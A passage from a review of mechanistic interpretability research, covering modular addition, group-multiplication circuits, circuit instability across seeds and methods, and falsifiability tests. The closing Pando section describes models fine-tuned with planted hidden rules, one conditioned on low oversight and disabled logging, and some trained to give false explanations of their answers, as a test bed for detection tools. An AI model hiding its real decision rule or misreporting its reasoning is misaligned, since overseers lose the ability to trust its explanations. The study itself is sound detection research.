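In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a more general method, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, you can identify a number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number.

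A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way. But each neuron tends to respond to numbers that are close together on one of the circles, which narrows the answer to a region of that circle. Combining the regions from several circles leaves a single number. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to find the regions.

The evidence covers transformers with both kinds of attention and plain MLP networks, with up to four layers. In the first layer, most neurons' inputs were close to a sum of two waves, one for *a* and one for *b*. Over a wide range of training settings, networks stayed fully accurate when McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with fitted waves. The number of circles grew with the logarithm of the modulus, and their theory predicts that this many circles are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones.

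All of this is consistent with the claim that Clock and Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues compare the general method to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. An explanation this general is true of both because it leaves out the step where they differ.

A second paper from an overlapping group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and argues that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The researchers downloaded the trained networks released by Zhong and colleagues and looked at groups of neurons that share a circle. If the network labelled a Clock had added the angles before this point, the neurons' inputs should have formed a ring with one position for each answer. They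 formed a filled disc instead, as in the Pizza, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

In hundreds of newly trained networks, the input pairs that activated neurons most were also distributed almost identically under the two kinds of attention. The two distributions differed by 0.02–0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical, and each differed by at least 0.17 from the distribution in a network that keeps the two embeddings separate until its first layer of neurons.

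The paper includes a theorem that the Clock can't occur if each neuron's input is a sum of one wave for *a* and one for *b*. That assumption already excludes the Clock's multiplication, so the case against the Clock depends on how well the assumption fits real networks. It fits well, but with ordinary attention, a few neurons also contain a wave in *a* + *b*, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplying.

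The older measures still differ between the two kinds of network, although neither always separates them. The distributions of gradient symmetricity differed by 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label a very strong difference. So attention changes how these networks compute, as Zhong and colleagues found. But it is now doubtful that a high score on their measures means a network follows the Clock's particular sequence of steps. The scores seem to track how far a network departs from simple averaging, and many networks lie in between.

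The circles have held up better than the explanations of how the network uses them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, though given the 34% figure, this seems to depend on the architecture and on how strictly one defines a circle. The circles are also the part of the explanation that someone who knows the task could most easily guess.

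### Representations and cosets with three cards

Modular addition is one case of group multiplication. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives another operation in the set. The set also includes doing nothing and a way to undo each operation. The six shuffles of three cards form a group called S3, and the 120 shuffles of five cards form S5. A network trained on S5 receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as performing both.

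If the cards A, B and C are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of the six shuffles corresponds to a movement of the triangle onto itself: leaving it alone, one of two rotations, or one of three reflections. Each movement has its own 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. An assignment of matrices with this property is a *representation*. S3 also has a simpler one, the sign representation, which assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

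A *coset* is a set of shuffles, such as the two that leave C in last place, giving ABC and BAC. Following both with the same extra shuffle produces another coset. For example, swapping the last two cards gives ACB and BCA, which both have C in the middle. A different extra shuffle gives CAB and CBA, with C in first place. Each of these three cosets contains all the shuffles that send C to a particular place.

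### First account: multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve these tasks with representations:

1. Look up the matrices for the two shuffles.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. For each possible answer, multiply by the matrix that undoes it, and add up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum is called the trace.

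With three cards, the inverse of the right answer undoes the combined shuffle, which gives a trace of 2. Answers that are wrong by a rotation get −1, and those wrong by a reflection get 0. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the Clock's logit. The proposal therefore extended the Clock to every finite group.

The researchers studied one S5 network with a single hidden layer in detail and gave four kinds of evidence:

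- **Logits:** the traces from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance. One was the sign representation. The other, called the standard representation, is the five-card counterpart of the triangle, with five corners in four dimensions.
- **Embeddings:** the same two representations accounted for practically everything in the embeddings.
- **Hidden layer:** the matrices for the combined shuffle could be reconstructed from the neurons' activity, with an error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard representation.
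- **Ablations:** removing the standard representation of the combined shuffle from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing what the algorithm treats as noise did no harm.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 S5 networks with different seeds, and the networks learned different sets of representations. Most often a network learned two, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. A second four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but five-dimensional ones were common. They also couldn't explain why the two four-dimensional representations appeared at different rates. They concluded that networks share a general algorithm, but that studying one network doesn't reveal which version another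 will learn.

### Second account: cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found the same representations in the weights. But when they looked at single neurons, each neuron's input from a shuffle took only a few distinct values and was the same for every shuffle in a coset. In 128 S5 networks and 100 S6 networks, more than 99% of neurons concentrated on cosets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly.

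The three cards show how a neuron could use this. The first shuffle moves C to some place, and the second shuffle takes the card from some place and puts it first. C ends up first only if these are the same place. Suppose the neuron assigns the numbers 2, 0 and −2 to the three places, and subtracts the number for the second shuffle from the number for the first. The result is 0 exactly when C ends up first, so a nonzero result rules that out. ReLU removes negative results, so a second neuron with the signs reversed must cover those cases. With enough neurons like these for different cards and places, the network can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying any matrices.

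The logits could match the traces closely without the network multiplying matrices. In the three-card example, the trace is the number of cards a shuffle leaves in place, minus one. Doing nothing leaves three in place (3 − 1 = 2), a rotation leaves none (0 − 1 = −1), and a reflection leaves one (1 − 1 = 0). A network that counts how many cards a candidate answer sends to the right place will therefore rank the answers just as matrix multiplication would. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection. They conclude that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, and they couldn't find evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

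They also tested their own account with interventions. The neurons in the card example, for instance, need a difference of exactly 0, so reversing the sign of one input should ruin the answer and reversing both should do no harm. The results matched the predictions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later repeated these interventions on a null model. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS.) They used networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the kind the explanation needs, so the networks can't be using them. Each figure below is the mean accuracy of 128 networks:

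| Intervention | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Taking the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases, which Stander and colleagues had thought too strange to predict from the matrix account. Some effects differ in size, but each intervention changes performance in the same direction in both cases. The interventions could have refuted the coset account and didn't, but networks without cosets give similar results, so these results are only weak evidence for it.

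### Third account: corners that change places

Wu and colleagues found both earlier accounts correct about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. The matrix account doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The coset account allows too many possibilities. In the card example, it allows the values 2, 0 and −2, but also 2, 0 and −0.001, which would make two of the places almost impossible to tell apart. It also explains little about the output weights.

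The third account starts from the corners of the triangle. The matrices in the representation permute the three corners, and Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors that the matrices permute a ρ-set, where ρ is the representation. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and the circuit has at least one neuron for every pair. The number a neuron assigns to each vector is the vector's position along a fixed direction that all neurons in the circuit share. The pair also determines the neuron's output weights.

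This explains both earlier observations. The neurons' weights come from the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They are also constant on cosets, because all the shuffles that move a corner to the same place give the same number.

The third account can also explain the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so the complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. More generally, Wu and colleagues report that the smaller a representation's smallest ρ-set, the more often the representation was learned. The frequencies were already known when they noticed this, but the account had not been built to fit them.

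### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than running it on every input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest margin by which its right answer beats the best wrong one.
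3. Calculate the most by which the difference between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of these.

For example, if the margin is 10 and the reduction can't exceed 6, the real network must be right. If the reduction could be as large as 12, the proof can't guarantee that the network is right, even if it is. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because step 3 measures the idealised network against the real weights. A plausible guess that doesn't resemble the network gets a bound near 0%.

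The compact proof saves time by using symmetry. In a network that follows the third account exactly, the logit of an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs of S5 shuffles, and one run of the idealised network is enough to find it. For a group with *n* members and a network with *m* neurons, the compact proof takes time proportional to *m* × *n*², compared with *m* × *n*³ for checking every input.

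Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from random starting weights and compared three ways to bound their accuracy:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Third account (ρ-sets) | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The third account reduced the time by about two thirds. Its lower bounds on accuracy averaged 50.4%, but they were close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

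The researchers also inspected the weights and found that 45% of the networks didn't fit the explanation, either because the neurons didn't share a single direction or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The 55% that did fit had a mean bound of 91.7%. That is enough to account for the overall mean, so the bounds for the networks that didn't fit must have been close to 0. About ten networks fitted the explanation but had bounds below 95%.

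The coset account gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues also trained versions without an output bias, a term the account doesn't cover, but the bound was still 0%. They couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account either, because it doesn't explain the ReLU step.

All the networks showed the patterns that both earlier accounts describe, including the 45% that the third account doesn't explain. Someone checking for those patterns would have concluded that every network was understood. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the exceptions when they tried and failed to prove bounds. Which networks were exceptions depended on chance in training, since the task and architecture were the same throughout. Networks whose neurons didn't share a direction tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that they had learned a poorer solution.

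A low bound is weaker evidence than a high one because it may reflect how researchers turned a verbal explanation into an idealised network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the coset account may have been too pessimistic. Its bound of 0% therefore shows only that nobody has yet made the account precise enough to guarantee anything about these networks, not that the account is false. This matters for McCracken and colleagues' conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets, because its main support outside modular addition is the coset account of S5 and S6.

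## Circuits that change with the seed, the sample and the method

In the group-multiplication networks, the training seed decided whether an explanation fitted. Papers on language models also report results "across seeds", but they don't all mean the same thing. Researchers can rerun a circuit study in three ways:

- **Train the network again**, from new initial weights. This tests a claim about a kind of network, such as "small transformers trained on text develop induction heads".
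- **Draw new prompts** for the same network. This tests a claim about how one network does a task, as opposed to how it handles particular sentences.
- **Change the method**, and keep the network and the prompts. This tests whether the circuit reflects the network or the analysis.

The IOI circuit could be a correct account of GPT-2 small even if no other network developed it. But if a new sample of ordinary IOI sentences led to a different circuit, that account would be in doubt.

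### How edge attribution patching works

Many of these studies use edge attribution patching (EAP) to find circuits, because it is cheap. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each attention head counts as having three separate inputs, and patching them one at a time would take tens of thousands of runs for every prompt. EAP estimates all the effects from one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each internal value changes:

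estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

If a value changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate is exact only if the gradient stays constant throughout the change. A refined version, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

The researcher then averages each edge's score over all the prompts and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value. Edges just above and just below the cutoff may have almost the same average, so a small change in the averages can change which edges are kept.

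### New prompts for the same network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), who had all worked on the XOR study, measured how much these circuits vary. They first patched edges in GPT-2 small exactly, without EAP's approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

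They then looked at whole circuits for three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original set at random, so that some appear twice and others not at all. They also generated fresh datasets and reworded the prompts. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

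overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

| What changed | Mean overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network. Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.56 have about 72 edges in common, so the bootstrap circuits were fairly similar. But their answers differed from the network's on 44% of prompts.

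The order of the rows is odd, because a fresh dataset adds its own sampling noise and so should change the circuit at least as much as reshuffling the old one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust, but that doesn't explain why fresh samples produced less fluctuation than reshuffling did. The rows also cover different cases, since the researchers didn't reword the subject–verb prompts.

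They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also note that the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its other edges vary.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Changing the method can alter the score of a circuit even if the circuit stays the same. The original IOI paper reported that its circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways:

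- **Edges or heads:** disabling all the edges outside the circuit, instead of all the heads outside it, gave much higher scores.
- **Replacement values:** values from a single other sentence gave lower scores than averages over many sentences.
- **Positions:** the score fell when they disabled heads at every word, including the words where the circuit says those heads matter.

The version closest to the circuit's description, with edges at particular words, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a stronger advantage than the whole network did.

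A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5) = 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The IOI paper averaged first. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt instead, the IOI circuit's scores were substantially higher, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

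Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled network that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens. One edge carries only position information, which is the same for every input. The edge therefore seems irrelevant when its value is swapped for the value from another input, but essential when its value is set to zero, which destroys the position information. An earlier study had included the edge in its "correct" circuit but searched by swapping in values from other inputs, and its three search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used such swaps both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

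A claim about a circuit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of replacement used. For IOI, replacing activations with zeros tests for everything the network needs, including whatever makes it predict that a name comes next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves that part in place, so it tests only how the network picks between the names.

### The same prompts, a different circuit

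Miller and colleagues mostly kept the circuit fixed, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits found by seven versions of EAP on the same data in the instruction-tuned Llama. On the greater-than task, one circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit, and on IOI the lowest overlap was 0.071.

Those IOI circuits were tiny, however. The figure of 0.071 comes from two circuits, one with six edges and one with nine, that share one edge (1/14). Each of the seven IOI circuits also disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts, so none explained it well. The greater-than result is better evidence of a problem, because circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared only three edges even though each matched the network on about 80% of prompts.

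Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, took this further and asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about a network. The question has legal weight, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how they work. Mahale varied seven choices on the IOI task in GPT-2 small:

- the quantity that the search tries to preserve
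- how to disable an edge
- which corrupted prompts to use
- how to score the circuit
- how strict a threshold to set for its size
- which version of the prompts to use
- the seed

Every option came from a published implementation. Changing the seed changes only which prompts are selected and doesn't involve retraining the network. After one search objective crashed, 15,840 combinations remained, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

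The median overlap between two circuits was 0.04. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is. The most common statement, for 41% of the circuits, was that the circuit is large and mostly in the early layers. The next most common, for 28%, was that it is small and mostly in the late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time.

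Much of that disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among pairs of circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.46% of cases, compared with 42.30% for random circuits of matching size. The discovered circuits therefore carry information about the network, but Mahale still considers them too unstable to file with a regulator.

The breakdown by size complicates both conclusions. Circuits of 10 edges account for nearly 90% of the disagreements behind the figure of 0.2746, but they got only about half of the examples right, so a careful analyst would have rejected them before writing any statement. The circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges all led to the same statement, and accuracy reached 95% at the largest sizes. But random circuits that large also lead to statements that agree with one another, because the circuits touch nearly every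 component.

The statements are also crude. The published IOI circuit has heads from the first layer to the last, so "early" and "late" could each correctly describe part of it.

A possible defence is that different circuits might do the same job. Mahale checked this by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits gave different verdicts (one right and one wrong) on 0.3972 of examples, and their agreement on the rest was almost exactly what chance would produce. For comparison, two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of examples:

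0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

So the circuits weren't interchangeable. No single choice explains the instability. Fixing the scoring measure reduced overall disagreement the most, from 73% to 59%, while fixing the seed made almost no difference. Mahale stresses that the study covers one model and one task, and has planned a repeat on Pythia-160M.

### Reducing the noise

Some of this variance is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of it to how EAP-IG combines its measurements. EAP-IG multiplies a value's total change by its average gradient. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step, then adds up the results.

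Suppose a value rises from 0 to 3 in the first step and from 3 to 4 in the second, and the output responds with a gradient of 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The value really contributes 3 to the output:

EAP-IG = 4 × (1 + 0)/2 = 2

CEAP = 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3

Wu and colleagues proved that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG may not. They also drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits in four networks with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

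They analysed each sentence template separately because different templates led to different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. IOI and greater-than circuits also depended on the template. In one case, they patched a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence, and the patch encouraged singular verbs in another.

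A better estimator can't remove this variance, because the network itself seems to work differently for different wordings. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a whole task may be unattainable. Claims about a single template are unaffected, but an average over many templates may describe a circuit that the network doesn't use for any of them.

They consider a third kind of variance largely benign. A circuit can be faithful on average but score terribly on single prompts. Their measure is

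unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / network's effect|

where the effect is how much the output changes between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the network's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. With effects of 0.8 and 0.5, the difference is larger (0.3) but unfaithfulness is 0.375. In their experiments, the extreme scores did come mostly from prompts where the network's own effect was close to zero. The same division by small numbers probably explains many of the huge percentages that Miller and colleagues found.

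### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with unstable edges by leaving them out. Their procedure works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete a random part of the dataset and find a circuit with what remains. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Keep a component if it appears in nearly all the circuits, for example more than 90%.
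3. Exclude it if it is missing from nearly all of them.
4. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the final circuit.

A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that no decision in steps 2 and 3 would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples. The value of *r* depends on the threshold τ in step 2 and the share *p* of examples deleted in step 1:

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

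For IOI in GPT-2 small, τ was 0.90 and *p* was 0.95, so *r* was 9. The certified circuit got every test prompt right with 58% fewer edges than the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit. On the greater-than task, it needed 75% fewer.

The paper's most striking stability figure, a mean overlap of 0.973, isn't comparable with the 0.561 for language models. It comes from ResNet-101, a network that classifies photographs. Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 40 times for each of 100 kinds of object, changing only the random deletions. The high overlap shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a repeatable result when the network and photographs stay the same.

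The guarantee covers only small edits to the dataset. The IOI dataset had 100 prompts, so nine edits are far fewer than a change of template would require. The guarantee also doesn't extend to another search method or a retrained network. Certification can't detect an irrelevant edge if the underlying method includes it every time. Anani and colleagues tested their circuits on altered prompts, and the certified ones did as well as the ordinary ones or better, but that is an experimental result and not part of the guarantee.

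### Which published circuits pass strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the whole network should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, how well the rest does on an example should be unrelated to how well the whole network does on it.
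- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit should matter more than most edges that researchers add to it at random.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two come from compiled networks, so the right answer is known. The other four come from trained networks and include the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
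|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests, but the tests are strict. A circuit that scored very slightly worse than the network on every example would fail equivalence, even though that wouldn't make it a bad explanation. The induction and docstring circuits also come from very small transformers, where a few edges can more easily perform the whole task.

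The IOI and greater-than circuits were both significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, and removing either did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the network. The failures therefore don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. In practice, the failure on minimality meant that Shi and colleagues could delete about half the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. It is too strong to claim that each of those edges contributes to the task.

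Passing results also call for some caution. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test fails to find a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real one.

### Language models trained again

None of the experiments so far retrained a language model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) did so with a small transformer that has two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports the roles of the heads in three new training runs, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists those in the original:

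| Training run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4 | 1.6, 1.7 |
| New run A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| New run B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| New run C | 0.6 | 0.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 1.3 |

The mechanism replicated in that every run developed all three types of head, with the previous-token heads in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. The heads' index numbers changed between runs, but this means little because nothing distinguishes heads in the same layer before training. The number of heads of each type also varied. Two of the runs had two previous-token and two induction heads, and the others had one of each.

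A well-read guesser would also have predicted this result. Induction heads use the output of previous-token heads, so in a two-layer network they have to be in the second layer. The guesser couldn't have known how many heads of each type a given run would produce.

In models with more layers, a head's position is less predictable. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for previous-token heads in retrained versions of Pythia-14M, a very small language model. The heads developed at very similar points in training, but their locations varied considerably. A claim about when such heads appear would have held up better across these runs than a claim about where they appear.

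In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads on a much larger scale. They used 26 network designs, training those with two, four or eight layers 50 times each and the 12-layer ones, which are the size of GPT-2 small, five times each. To score a head, they found the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of each of the other networks, then averaged those similarities. A score of 1 means that every other network has a head with the same attention pattern.

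In one eight-layer design, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the designs with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. In GPT-2 small, that range includes the Induction and S-Inhibition Heads of the IOI circuit. This is a reason to check whether those heads recur, but it doesn't test the circuit.

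Part of the dip may come from the measure. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. A good match is easier to find among similar heads. The measure also compares only where heads attend, so it would not distinguish the Name Movers from the Negative Name Movers.

Two other results give more hope of finding the same mechanism again. Training with AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper networks and hardly changed how well those networks predicted text. The residual stream was also more stable than the heads that write to it, though the comparison is loose because Bali and colleagues measured the two differently. Networks may arrive at similar intermediate results through different heads. If so, a claim about what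 information is present at some depth should be more likely to hold after retraining than a claim about which head put it there.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that followed circuits through training and across model sizes and found the high-level mechanisms consistent. They add that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it exists in a version trained with another seed. Researchers can already run such checks on small models using public checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine released versions of Pythia-14M, each with 154 training checkpoints, to see whether heads that help with ambiguous words arise at similar times and places.

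## Tests in which the familiar explanation is wrong

Someone who knew the literature would have predicted that every retrained transformer develops induction heads. A test can distinguish such a guess from a finding only if the guess could turn out to be wrong, so researchers need cases in which the familiar explanation and its rivals predict different results.

### What a falsifiable claim adds to a score

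Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, called for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. They cite a 2018 study in which many of these maps looked nearly the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes, often produced similar pictures. It has no access to the network, so it served as a guess baseline. The maps had looked convincing partly because edges also stand out to people.

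Leavitt and Morcos then strengthen a hypothesis step by step. It concerns neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves:

- **Very weak:** such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No result could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- **Weak:** if such neurons are important, the network should contain some. Finding them proves little, since some may exist by chance and the network may not use them.
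- **Average:** disabling them should lower the network's accuracy.
- **Strong:** disabling curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most. If the network instead spreads curves over many neurons, disabling that combined direction should do more damage.

The strong version predicts where the damage will occur and how it will vary, and it specifies a rival explanation that predicts something else. An explanation can score high on faithfulness without meeting any of these conditions.

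In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think that causal methods have brought interpretability closer to this standard, but many results still fall short. In their example, a translation model must choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish and picks the masculine. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that tracks doctors and one that tracks men would then be active on the same sentences, but only the first would be evidence of bias. One could tell them apart using sentences about female doctors and male teachers.

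### A worked test for an induction head

Researchers often look for induction heads with prompts made of random tokens followed by an exact copy. An induction head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. If the copy starts after 50 tokens, that token is always 49 positions back, so a head that simply looks 49 positions back would get the same score. Changing the length of the repeated block separates the two:

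| Tokens before the copy | Current position | Same token earlier | Induction head attends to | 49-back head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| 30 | 53 | 23 | 24 | 4 |
| 70 | 93 | 23 | 24 | 44 |

Some gaps wouldn't work. If a block of 25 tokens appears three times, the token at position 73 also occurs at positions 23 and 48. The 49-back head attends from position 73 to position 24, just after the first of those occurrences, so it passes again.

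This is probably an induction head, since a head that always looks 49 positions back would be strange. But the score on 50-token blocks can't distinguish the two, so the evidence for an induction head comes from testing a few more prompts.

Passing the test rules out only this alternative explanation. The head might instead match the last two tokens rather than just the last one. Random tokens rarely repeat within a block, so the two kinds of head usually behave alike. A sequence such as A B … C A D … C A distinguishes them, because a head that matches only "A" could attend to B or D, while one that matches "C A" should attend to D.

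Induction heads can also differ in which earlier copy of a phrase they attend to, which a test with only one earlier copy cannot show. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times. One induction head in layer 15 favoured the most recent repetition, another favoured the first, and a third divided its attention about equally among them.

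### Pando: rules that nobody could guess from the topic

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on rules they had planted in language models. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car or whether a request violates a policy. Each question lists ten facts, and the planted rule depends on one to four of them.

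Under one illustrative rule, the model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers drew the actual rules at random, so knowing about cars or policies doesn't help anyone guess which facts determine the answer.

A third of the models learned only the answers, and another third also learned to explain them truthfully. The rest learned to give a false explanation, which Zhong and colleagues took from a second random rule that used none of the same facts. For example, such a model might answer yes by following the rule about oversight, logging and risk, but give the explanation that the user was unauthorised and had a low trust score.

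For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten questions with the model's answers, plus at most one extra source of information about those ten cases. It wrote down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new questions. These are the percentages of the model's answers that they predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
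| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity to word embeddings | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| *Tree vote (no language model)* | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

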